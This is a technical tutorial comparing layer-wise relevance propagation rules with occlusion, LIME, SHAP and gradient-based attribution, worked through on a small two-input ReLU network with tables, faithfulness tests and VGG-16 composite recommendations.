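# Layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition as alternatives to perturbation-based explanation of neural networks

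## Explaining a prediction by perturbing inputs or by a backward pass

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It passes the network's output score backward, layer by layer, until every pixel of an image or every word of a text has a share of it. Researchers proposed deep Taylor decomposition as a mathematical theory to justify the formulas of this backward pass. The best-known alternatives, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), do not use the network's internal workings in their general form. They change the input many times and record how the output changes. LRP dates from 2015, LIME from 2016 and SHAP from 2017.

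Explanation methods often give conflicting results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. Much of this disagreement appears even in a network small enough to work through by hand.

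### Networks, logits and attributions

A feed-forward neural network consists of neurons in successive layers. Each neuron receives the activations (output numbers) of the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. In a ReLU network, short for rectified linear unit, that function replaces negative numbers with zero:

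$$a_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the lower layer, $w_{jk}$ is the weight between neurons $j$ and $k$, and $b_k$ is the bias. The lowest activations are the input features, such as pixel values or the vectors that represent words. A classifier's top layer usually omits the final ReLU and holds one raw score per class, called the logit. A further function converts the logits into probabilities. For a chosen class, the whole network is a function $f(x)$ of the input $x$.

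An attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, for how much each feature contributed to one prediction. For a linear model $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, the obvious score for feature $i$ is $\beta_i x_i$. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that even this score implicitly compares $x_i$ with 0. In its example, a model takes height, weight and gender as inputs. Coding male as 0 gives a man's gender a score of 0. Coding male as 1, and adjusting the model so that its predictions stay the same, changes that score to −10. The value that stands for a missing feature, zero in both cases, is called the baseline.

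People usually want an attribution because a model can reach high accuracy without having learned the right thing. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but the attribution for one post highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so accuracy on them could not reveal the problem.

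Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list this kind of debugging among the uses of explanations, along with detecting bias and establishing who is responsible for a harmful decision. The law also creates some pressure to explain decisions. Chen and colleagues cite the "right to explanation" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the notices that US lenders must give under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* that lawyers disagree about the European clauses.

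An attribution used for debugging must be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network used. Faithfulness is different from plausibility, which is how well an attribution agrees with what a person would have pointed to. The highlighted word "Posting" was useful for debugging because it was implausible.

### A network with two inputs

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases:

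$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2) - \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$$

One hidden neuron adds the inputs and the other subtracts $x_2$ from $x_1$; the output is the first activation minus the second. At the input $(2, 1)$ the hidden activations are 3 and 1, so $f = 2$. With zero as the baseline, there are four ways to keep or mask the two features:

| Features kept | Input to the network | Output |
|---|---|---|
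| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | (2, 0) | 0 |
| $x_2$ only | (0, 1) | 1 |
| both | (2, 1) | 2 |

Alone, $x_1$ produces an output of 0 and $x_2$ produces an output of 1. The other unit of output appears only when both inputs are present, and the methods below differ mostly in how they assign it.

### Occlusion

Perturbation-based methods remove or change parts of the input and record how the output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 methods that simulate removing features, including LIME and SHAP. They described each method by how it removes features, which model behavior it examines, and how it summarizes the results as a score for each feature.

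Occlusion is the simplest case. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for image networks: slide a patch of a fixed color across the picture and record how far the class score drops at each position. The score of a feature or patch $i$ is

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } i \text{ set to the baseline})$$

In the small network, masking $x_1$ lowers the output from 2 to 1, and masking $x_2$ lowers it to 0. Occlusion therefore gives $(1, 2)$. The scores sum to 3, although the output is 2, because removing either feature turns off the joint unit, so both features receive full credit for it. Redundant features cause the opposite error. If either of two words is enough to trigger a prediction, removing just one leaves the prediction unchanged, so both score zero.

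### LIME

LIME removes many random sets of features and fits a regression to the model's outputs, rather than removing features one at a time. It uses features that a person can understand, which may differ from the model's own inputs. For text, these are the distinct words in the document. For images, they are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar color. A vector $z$ of zeros and ones records which of the $d$ features are present. The choice of features limits what the explanation can express. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues noted that superpixels cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

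The next step is to draw random masks, build the corresponding inputs and run the model on each. A kernel then gives every masked input a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, so that the fit concentrates on the neighborhood of the prediction. The last step fits a linear surrogate, a simple model that imitates the network on the masked inputs, by weighted least squares:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big( f(x^{(i)}) - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij} \Big)^2$$

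Here $x^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th masked input, $\pi_i$ is its weight, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if feature $j$ is present in that input. The coefficients $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_d$ are the attribution. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first selected a limited number of features with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, then fitted the surrogate using only those features.

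The released software for images differs from the paper in several details. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out its defaults. An algorithm called quickshift cuts the image into superpixels. For each of 1,000 samples, a fair coin decides for every superpixel whether it stays or gives way to its own mean color. A sample with $s$ of its $d$ superpixels masked receives the weight

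$$\pi = \exp\left( -\frac{\big(1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}\,\big)^2}{2 \cdot 0.25^2} \right)$$

and the regression is a ridge regression, which adds a mild penalty on large coefficients.

If the four masked versions of the small network's input have equal weight, the coefficient of feature $j$ is twice the difference between the mean output when $j$ is present and the overall mean output, as Garreau and Mardaoui showed. The overall mean is 0.75. The mean is 1 when $x_1$ is present and 1.5 when $x_2$ is present, so their coefficients are 0.5 and 1.5 respectively. The intercept is −0.25. For the unmasked input, the surrogate predicts $-0.25 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 1.75$ instead of 2, and its other three predictions are also off by 0.25. No linear function can fit all four outputs exactly because of the joint unit.

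The coefficients depend on the kernel. If the kernel gives no weight to the sample with both features masked, a linear function fits the remaining three points exactly, and its coefficients are $(1, 2)$, the occlusion scores. The default kernel comes very close to this, with a weight of 1 for the original input, about 0.5 for an input with one of two features masked, and about 0.0003 for the fully masked input. Without the ridge penalty, the resulting coefficients are 0.999 and 1.999.

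With a hundred superpixels, by contrast, nearly every random mask removes between 40 and 60 of them. The weights of these masks range only from about 0.67 down to 0.34, so the fit is closer to the equal-weight case. The same default setting can therefore behave like occlusion on an input with few features and like an average over half-masked images on an input with many.

### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

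The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit $v(S)$ depends on which set $S$ of employees comes to work. An employee's marginal contribution is the rise in profit when that employee joins a given group, and the Shapley value is a weighted average of these rises over all groups. For a network, the players are the features, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. With $N$ for the set of all $d$ features:

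$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\ \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when all features arrive in random order. Two features have two possible orders. $x_1$ adds 0 if it arrives first and 1 if it arrives second, so its score is the average, 0.5. $x_2$ adds 1 if it arrives first and 2 if it arrives second, so its score is 1.5.

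Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, which for a network is the output minus the output at the baseline.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

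Sarpong and Commey outline why no other formula satisfies the axioms. In a game with value 1 if every member of some group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise, the dummy axiom gives players outside $T$ nothing, and symmetry and efficiency give each member $1/|T|$. Any game whose empty set has value 0 is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its shares too. The small network is the sum of two such games, one with value 1 when $x_2$ is present and the other with value 1 when both features are. The joint unit's value is split equally between the features, so $x_2$ gets $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $x_1$ gets $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

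Equal-weight LIME gives the same two numbers only because there are two features. Garreau and Mardaoui tested LIME on an artificial detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is lit. When the shape fell across $p$ superpixels, each received a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$, so the total shrinks as the segmentation divides the shape more finely. For three superpixels, LIME gives 0.25 each and 0.75 in total, whereas the Shapley values are $1/3$ each and sum to 1. For six, LIME gives 0.03 each and the Shapley values are 0.17.

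The sum in the Shapley formula runs over a number of sets that doubles with every additional feature, so for images and long texts people have to estimate it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, found that a regression of LIME's form returns exact Shapley values if it has no penalty term and uses a particular kernel:

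$$\pi(z) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\ |z|\ (d - |z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features present. This is Kernel SHAP. The weight is infinite for the fully masked and the unmasked input, which in practice means that the surrogate must match the network exactly on those two. Among the rest, inputs with almost everything present and inputs with almost everything masked weigh equally and weigh most. LIME's kernel favors only the former. In practice Kernel SHAP draws a sample of masks, and its results are then estimates.

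In the small network, the two infinite weights fix the intercept at 0 and force $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 2$. Under these constraints, we choose $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ to be as close as possible to $f(2, 0) = 0$ and $f(0, 1) = 1$, respectively, weighting the two errors equally. The solution is $(\phi_1, \phi_2) = (0.5, 1.5)$.

Lundberg and Lee argued that the feature scores in a linear surrogate explanation should be Shapley values. They required three properties: the surrogate must match the model's output on the input being explained, missing features must get no credit, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. Only Shapley values have all three. LIME's kernel is chosen heuristically and violates the first or the third, as the 1.75 above illustrates.

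They also asked people to divide credit. In one story, a sickness score was 5 with either fever or cough alone, but 2 with both. For a patient with both symptoms, Shapley values assign 1 to each symptom, while occlusion assigns −3 to each, since removing either one raises the score. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME or a third method. This supports the axioms as an account of fair division, but it is weaker support for SHAP as a description of a network, because the participants already knew how the score worked. The axioms also take $v$ as given, so someone must decide what the output "without" a feature means. A fixed baseline is the simplest choice, but Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by averaging over possible values of the missing features.

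### The gradient, and gradient times input

Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP are model-agnostic because they need only the model's outputs. Backward methods use the network's weights and activations, which makes them model-specific. The simplest backward explanation is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives $\partial f / \partial x_i$. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all of them in a single pass from the output to the input.

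Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, object that the gradient explains the wrong quantity. It measures what would make an image more or less of a car, and the question was what makes it a car. Multiplying each derivative by the value of its feature addresses this:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

A feature now scores highly only if it is present in the input and the network responds to it. In a ReLU network without biases, the scores sum exactly to the output. Scaling the input of such a network by any positive $t$ scales every activation by $t$, so $f(t x) = t f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ at $t = 1$ gives $\sum_i x_i\, \partial f / \partial x_i = f(x)$. With biases, the sum generally differs from the output.

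Near $(2, 1)$ both hidden neurons of the small network are active, so the function there is $(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$. The gradient is $(0, 2)$, and gradient times input is also $(0, 2)$. These attributions correctly sum to the output, 2, but the attribution to $x_1$ is zero even though deleting $x_1$ halves the output. As $x_1$ decreases from 2 to 1, the output stays at 2. Below 1 the subtracting neuron is off, and the output falls steadily to 1 at $x_1 = 0$. The gradient describes one linear region of the network, a connected set of inputs on which a ReLU network has one constant gradient, and replacing $x_1$ with zero leaves that region.

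| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 (intercept −0.25) |
| LIME, default kernel without ridge | 0.999 | 1.999 | 2.998 (intercept −0.998) |
| Shapley values, Kernel SHAP | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Every row is correct, because removing $x_1$ changes the output even though an infinitesimal change to $x_1$ does not. LRP also works backward from the output, but it replaces the derivative with its own rules for dividing the score at each neuron.

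### Three kinds of test

Researchers test faithfulness indirectly because an ordinary network has no known correct attribution to compare against. Most of the evidence on LRP and competing methods comes from three kinds of test.

A deletion test removes features in order of attributed importance and measures how fast the output falls. Montavon and colleagues describe the version known as pixel-flipping: record $f(x)$, remove the feature with the highest score, record the output again, and continue until nothing is left. For images the removed unit may be a small patch that turns black; for text it is a word whose vector becomes zero. They score the result by the area under the curve of recorded outputs, where a small area is good. Other studies use the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), where a large value is good. With $x^{(k)}$ for the input after $k$ removals and $L$ for the number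 of removals, it is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L + 1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \big)$$

averaged over many test inputs. In the small network, removing $x_2$ first gives the outputs 2, 0, 0 and an AOPC of $4/3$. Removing $x_1$ first gives 2, 1, 0 and an AOPC of 1. The test therefore favors any attribution that ranks $x_2$ above $x_1$. Every row of the table does so, and all five get the same result: a deletion test examines the order of the features and ignores the size of their scores.

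The test also tends to favor perturbation-based methods because it perturbs inputs in the same way. Occlusion ranks first whichever feature causes the largest drop when removed alone, so no other method using the same features and baseline can produce a larger drop on the first step. The output may also fall simply because an image with black patches resembles nothing in the training data. Hooker and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey review, responded by retraining the network on the masked data before measuring its accuracy. This addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs but requires many training runs, and the retrained network is no longer the one whose prediction needed explaining.

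A ground-truth test uses a model whose relevant features the experimenter already knows. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers, in which the experimenter plants an artificial shortcut word in the training data, verifies that the trained model uses it, and checks whether the attribution ranks it near the top. Such tests can establish that a feature matters, but seldom how much it should score. Even the two-input network, which is completely known, has several defensible attributions. Image studies often use a bounding box that a person drew around the object in place of a known ground truth. An attribution inside the box is plausible, but if the network recognized a boat by the water around it, a faithful attribution would fall outside the box.

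Model randomization tests whether an attribution depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing the trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time or cumulatively, and recomputing the attribution. If the heatmap looks much the same afterward, it cannot have explained the trained weights and may only show edges in the image. A faithful method must pass this test, but passing is far from sufficient to show that a method is faithful, because scores computed from the weights by an arbitrary formula would also change.

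## How layer-wise relevance propagation distributes a prediction

LRP began as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start the backward pass by setting the relevance of the output neuron to the output itself, $f(x)$. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it. The amount that neuron $k$ passes down to neuron $j$ is a message, $R_{j \leftarrow k}$, and the messages must satisfy two equations:

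$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}$$

The left equation requires each neuron to pass on exactly the relevance it holds. The right equation defines a neuron's relevance as the sum of the messages that reach it from above. Together they imply conservation, meaning that the relevance in every layer, including the pixels, sums to $f(x)$. A score is then evidence for the class if it is positive and against it if negative.

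For a network with many classes, the pass normally starts from the logit of the predicted class, with all other outputs set to zero. It can also start from the logit of a different class to show what in the image supports that class.

A decomposition can satisfy conservation and still mislead, as Bach and colleagues showed with a linear classifier. If we divide the classifier's output among the features in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions, the shares sum to the output but all have the same sign, so a feature that lowered the score looks like evidence for the class. The top layer of the two-input network from the previous section is also a linear classifier. At the input $(2, 1)$, the hidden activations are 3 and 1, and the output is $3 - 1 = 2$. Dividing by absolute size assigns 1.5 to the first neuron and 0.5 to the second. The actual contributions, 3 and −1, also sum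 to 2, and they correctly show that the second neuron reduced the output.

Bach and colleagues suggested further constraints, for example that a larger positive contribution should not receive a smaller share of the relevance. Many propagation rules satisfy these constraints, and they give different results. Any test result for LRP, good or bad, is therefore a result for the particular rules used.

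### The basic rule and its link to the gradient

The simplest rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to it:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, R_k, \qquad z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$$

Here $z_k$ is the sum that neuron $k$ computes before its ReLU. Later papers call this rule LRP-0 or LRP-z. In the small network, the output neuron has a relevance of 2 and receives contributions of 3 and −1. The adding neuron therefore gets $\tfrac{3}{2} \cdot 2 = 3$ and the subtracting neuron gets $\tfrac{-1}{2} \cdot 2 = -1$.

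One layer down, the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ contribute 2 and 1 to the adding neuron, which divides its relevance of 3 into 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. They contribute 2 and −1 to the subtracting neuron, whose sum is 1. Its relevance is −1, so it sends $\tfrac{2}{1} \cdot (-1) = -2$ to $x_1$ and $\tfrac{-1}{1} \cdot (-1) = 1$ to $x_2$.

| Input | Message from the adding neuron | Message from the subtracting neuron | Relevance |
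|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The result, $(0, 2)$, is the same as gradient times input. This is no coincidence: the two methods agree in every ReLU network. Suppose that $R_k = a_k\, \partial f / \partial a_k$ for all neurons in some layer. This is true at the output, where both sides equal $f(x)$. An active ReLU neuron has $a_k = z_k$, so the division by $z_k$ cancels the factor $a_k$:

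$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, a_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j \sum_k w_{jk} \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

The sum runs over active neurons only, because inactive ones have zero relevance and pass no gradient back. The last step uses the chain rule. Repeating the argument layer by layer gives $x_i\, \partial f / \partial x_i$ at the input. The equality also holds in networks with biases if $z_k$ includes the bias.

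LRP-0 therefore adds nothing to gradient times input and has the same weakness. In a deep ReLU network, the gradient can change abruptly between nearly identical inputs because they fall into different linear regions. This is known as gradient shattering, and it makes heatmaps look like noise. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the topmost layers of an image network.

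### The epsilon rule

LRP-0 can also produce very large messages that nearly cancel. If a neuron receives contributions of 10 and −9.9, its sum is 0.1, and for each unit of relevance it sends down 100 and −99. Bach and colleagues limited this by adding a small positive number $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k$$

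with the sign of zero taken as positive. The proportions between a neuron's messages stay the same. What changes is the total, which shrinks by the factor $|z_k| / (|z_k| + \varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a neuron whose sum is 10 passes on 91% of its relevance, and a neuron whose sum is 0.1 passes on 9%. The rule thus filters out neurons whose inputs were weak or contradictory, which leaves a sparser heatmap.

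The drawback of adding $\varepsilon$ is that relevance is no longer conserved. With $\varepsilon = 1$ in both layers of the small network, the output neuron passes on two thirds of its relevance, so the hidden neurons receive 2 and −0.67. The adding neuron then passes on three quarters of its relevance, and the subtracting neuron passes on half. The inputs receive about $(0.33, 0.83)$, which sums to 1.17, so 0.83 of the original 2 is lost.

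If $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the epsilon rule only prevents division by zero and behaves like LRP-0. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) left the epsilon rule out of its results table because the results were identical to those of LRP-0. If $\varepsilon$ is very large, it absorbs all the relevance.

### Rules that favor positive contributions

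The alpha-beta rule avoids near-zero denominators by dividing relevance separately among positive and negative contributions. Let $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ be the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$, $P_k$ the sum of all positive contributions to neuron $k$, and $N_k$ the sum of all negative ones. The bias belongs to whichever sum matches its sign. In the form that Samek and colleagues give, the rule is then

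$$R_j = \sum_k R_k \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{jk}^+}{P_k} - \beta\, \frac{z_{jk}^-}{N_k} \right), \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

A superscript plus keeps positive numbers and replaces the rest with zero, and a superscript minus does the same for negative numbers.

The sign convention for $\beta$ has changed, which can confuse readers of older papers. In 2015, Bach and colleagues wrote a plus sign between the two fractions and required $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so what is now written as $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ was $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ in their notation. Kohlbrenner and colleagues kept the 2015 convention but named their variants by $\alpha$ alone, whose value is the same in both conventions.

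With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, a neuron of relevance $R$ sends $2R$ to the inputs that excited it and $-R$ to those that inhibited it. This conserves relevance only if the neuron has both kinds of input. The adding neuron in the small network has no negative contributions, so its second fraction is $0/0$. If we count that as zero, the neuron passes on twice the relevance it received, and the inputs receive about $(1.33, 4.67)$, which sums to 6 even though the output is 2.

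Even when conservation holds, the absolute amount of relevance can triple at each layer before positive and negative messages cancel. Montavon and colleagues report in their 2017 survey that $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ worked well on CaffeNet, an early image network, but that $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. This growth at each layer may explain the difference.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, negative contributions drop out altogether. If a layer's inputs are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU, what remains is known as the z+ rule. Neuron $k$ passes a share $p_{jk}$ of its relevance to neuron $j$:

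$$p_{jk} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+}, \qquad R_j = \sum_k p_{jk} R_k$$

Every share lies between 0 and 1, so messages cannot grow, and there is no parameter to choose. Excitation Backprop, which was developed independently, is equivalent to this rule. But a positive output can never yield a negative score, so the heatmap cannot show evidence against the class. The maps also depend little on which class is being explained. This is a serious problem and is discussed in a later section.

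In the small network, the z+ rule sends the whole output to the adding neuron and then divides it 2 to 1 between $x_1$ and $x_2$, giving scores of about $(1.33, 0.67)$. $x_1$ now ranks above $x_2$. The scores in effect explain $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, scaled down from 3 to 2, because the rule leaves out the subtracting neuron, through which $x_1$ cancels its own effect.

The gamma rule is a compromise between LRP-0 and the z+ rule. It keeps negative contributions but enlarges the positive weights:

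$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j \big(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+\big)}{\sum_j a_j \big(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+\big)}\, R_k$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives LRP-0, and as $\gamma$ grows the rule approaches the z+ rule. Increasing $\gamma$ helps with the neuron whose contributions are 10 and −9.9. Setting $\gamma = 0.25$ changes them to 12.5 and −9.9, which shrinks the messages per unit of relevance from 100 and −99 to about 4.8 and −3.8.

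With $\gamma = 1$ in the small network, the contributions to the output neuron become 6 and −1. The adding neuron receives a relevance of $\tfrac{6}{5} \cdot 2 = 2.4$ and the subtracting neuron receives −0.4. The adding neuron sends 1.6 to $x_1$ and 0.8 to $x_2$. The subtracting neuron, with contributions of 4 and −1, sends about −0.53 to $x_1$ and 0.13 to $x_2$. The total relevance is about 1.07 for $x_1$ and 0.93 for $x_2$.

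| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 (same as gradient times input) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.07 | 0.93 | 2 |
| z+ | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The Shapley values lie between LRP-0, which gives $x_1$ nothing, and the z+ rule, which gives it most of the output. A gamma rule with $\gamma \approx 0.18$ would match them at this input. At $(3, 1)$, the Shapley values are the same but the matching $\gamma$ is about 0.16, so no single $\gamma$ reproduces the Shapley values at every input, even for this network. Above $\gamma \approx 0.78$, the ranking of the two features reverses, and the attribution does worse on the deletion test.

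This does not make the z+ rule worse than LRP-0 in general. The small network has strong cancellation and only two layers, so it shows the drawback of ignoring negative contributions but not the benefit, which is less noise in deep networks. Samek and colleagues argue that the positive or negative effect of a single pixel is hard to identify in a stack of many convolutional layers. They consider it more practical to assign relevance to groups of pixels, and favoring positive contributions does this.

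### A rule for pixels

The gamma and z+ rules assume non-negative inputs. Pixel values often violate this, because image networks usually shift them so that the average is near zero. For the lowest layer, researchers use a rule based on the smallest and largest values, $l_i$ and $h_i$, that each pixel can take. It is known as the $z^B$ rule, with B for "box":

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{x_i w_{ik} - l_i w_{ik}^+ - h_i w_{ik}^-}{\sum_i \big( x_i w_{ik} - l_i w_{ik}^+ - h_i w_{ik}^- \big)}\, R_k$$

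The numerator is $(x_i - l_i)\, w_{ik}$ for a positive weight and $(x_i - h_i)\, w_{ik}$ for a negative weight. The first is proportional to how far the pixel lies above its minimum and the second to how far it lies below its maximum, so neither can be negative.

Suppose the inputs of the small network can range from 0 to 3. The input $x_2 = 1$ contributes −1 to the subtracting neuron under the other rules, but it contributes 2 under this rule because an $x_2$ of 3 would have turned the neuron off. A feature can therefore receive relevance because of values it could have taken but didn't.

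In an example from *Tutorial*, a guide to programming LRP (Montavon, 2016), the heatmap for a handwritten 3 highlights two bars of empty background beside the digit. Ink there would probably have turned the 3 into an 8. The bounded-input rule, like the gamma and z+ rules, can be derived from deep Taylor decomposition, as the next section shows.

### Biases, pooling and batch normalization

A bias takes part in the forward pass, but it is not an input feature, and no pixel can hold its share. Under LRP-0, the messages that leave neuron $k$ sum to

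$$R_k \left( 1 - \frac{b_k}{z_k} \right)$$

A positive bias in an active neuron absorbs part of the relevance, and a negative bias adds some. If the inputs contribute 2 and 1, the bias is −1 and the neuron's relevance is 2, the messages to the inputs are 2 and 1, which sum to 1 more than the relevance. Bach and colleagues allow this difference to be spread over the inputs. That restores the total, but it credits the features with the effect of the bias, which does not depend on them. People who say that a relevance map sums to the logit usually mean that it does so approximately.

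Pooling layers shrink an image by summarizing small neighborhoods. Average pooling is a linear layer with constant positive weights, so the ordinary rules apply. Max pooling passes on only the largest activation and is commonly treated in two ways. Samek and colleagues describe a winner-take-all scheme, which sends all the relevance to that activation. Montavon treats max pooling as average pooling during the backward pass, which spreads the relevance over the neighborhood.

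Batch normalization causes more trouble. It rescales the output $y$ of a layer during training, but in a finished network it is a fixed operation, $g\,(y - \mu)/\sqrt{v + \delta} + c$, where all the symbols except $y$ are constants. If the layer below is linear, with weight $w$ and bias $b$, the two operations can merge into one linear layer:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{v + \delta}}\, w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{v + \delta}}\,(b - \mu) + c$$

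The merger does not change the function the network computes, but it changes the scores that most LRP rules give. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu et al., 2022) describes this as a failure of implementation invariance, the principle that two networks computing the same function should get the same explanation. The gradient satisfies this principle, as do methods that use only the network's outputs, such as LIME and SHAP.

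Under the z+ rule, LRP can assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the function. For example, a network can compute $\max(0, x_2)$ by first computing $u = x_1 + x_2$ and $v = x_1$, and then $\max(0, u - v)$. At $(x_1, x_2) = (2, 1)$, the output is 1. The z+ rule assigns all of it to $u$, then redistributes two thirds of it from $u$ to $x_1$. LRP-0 gives the correct relevances, $(0, 1)$, because the contributions along the two paths from $x_1$ cancel.

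Pahde and colleagues compared explanations of four image networks before and after merging, using a deletion test that blurred image regions and scored the result by AOPC. For DenseNet-121, merging raised the AOPC of two standard LRP composites from 0.25 and 0.26 to 0.33. For ResNet-18, it changed neither score. For EfficientNet-B0, it lowered one composite's score from 0.29 to 0.20 and raised the other's from 0.28 to 0.30. Merging usually helps, but these results suggest that it does not always make an explanation more faithful.

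### The backward pass in code

LRP-0, the epsilon rule and the gamma rule need only one procedure, which Montavon divides into four steps. Let $\rho$ be a function that modifies the weights: for LRP-0 and epsilon it leaves them alone, and for gamma it adds $\gamma w^+$. For each layer, from the top down:

1. Run the layer forward with the modified weights: $z_k = \varepsilon + \sum_j a_j\, \rho(w_{jk})$, with the modified bias included in the sum.
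2. Divide the relevance by the result: $s_k = R_k / z_k$.
3. Send this ratio backward through the same weights: $c_j = \sum_k \rho(w_{jk})\, s_k$.
4. Multiply by the activation: $R_j = a_j c_j$.

Step 3 is the computation that backpropagation performs in a linear layer. A programmer can therefore treat $s_k$ as constant, take the gradient of $\sum_k z_k s_k$ with respect to the activations, and let standard software handle convolutions. An explanation takes one forward pass to store the activations and one modified backward pass. The bounded-input rule uses the same steps with the original, the positive and the negative weights.

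### Composites

Early applications of LRP used one rule throughout the network. Practitioners gradually moved to composites, which assign different rules to different layers. Montavon, Binder and colleagues, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, an overview published in 2019, set out the recommendation that many later papers follow. Montavon's tutorial applies it to VGG-16, an image network with 13 convolutional layers in five blocks and three fully connected layers on top:

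| Part of VGG-16 | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fully connected layers | LRP-0 |
| Upper two convolutional blocks | Epsilon, with $\varepsilon$ equal to 0.25 times the typical size of $z$ in the layer |
| Lower three convolutional blocks | Gamma, with $\gamma = 0.25$ |
| Pixels | Bounded-input rule |

Near the output, the function left to explain is simple, so LRP-0 is not yet noisy, and its negative messages separate one class from another. In lower layers, noise becomes the bigger problem, and the rules increasingly suppress or outweigh negative contributions. In Montavon's example photograph of a castle, the heatmap marks the castle's outline as evidence for the class "castle" and a traffic sign as evidence against it.

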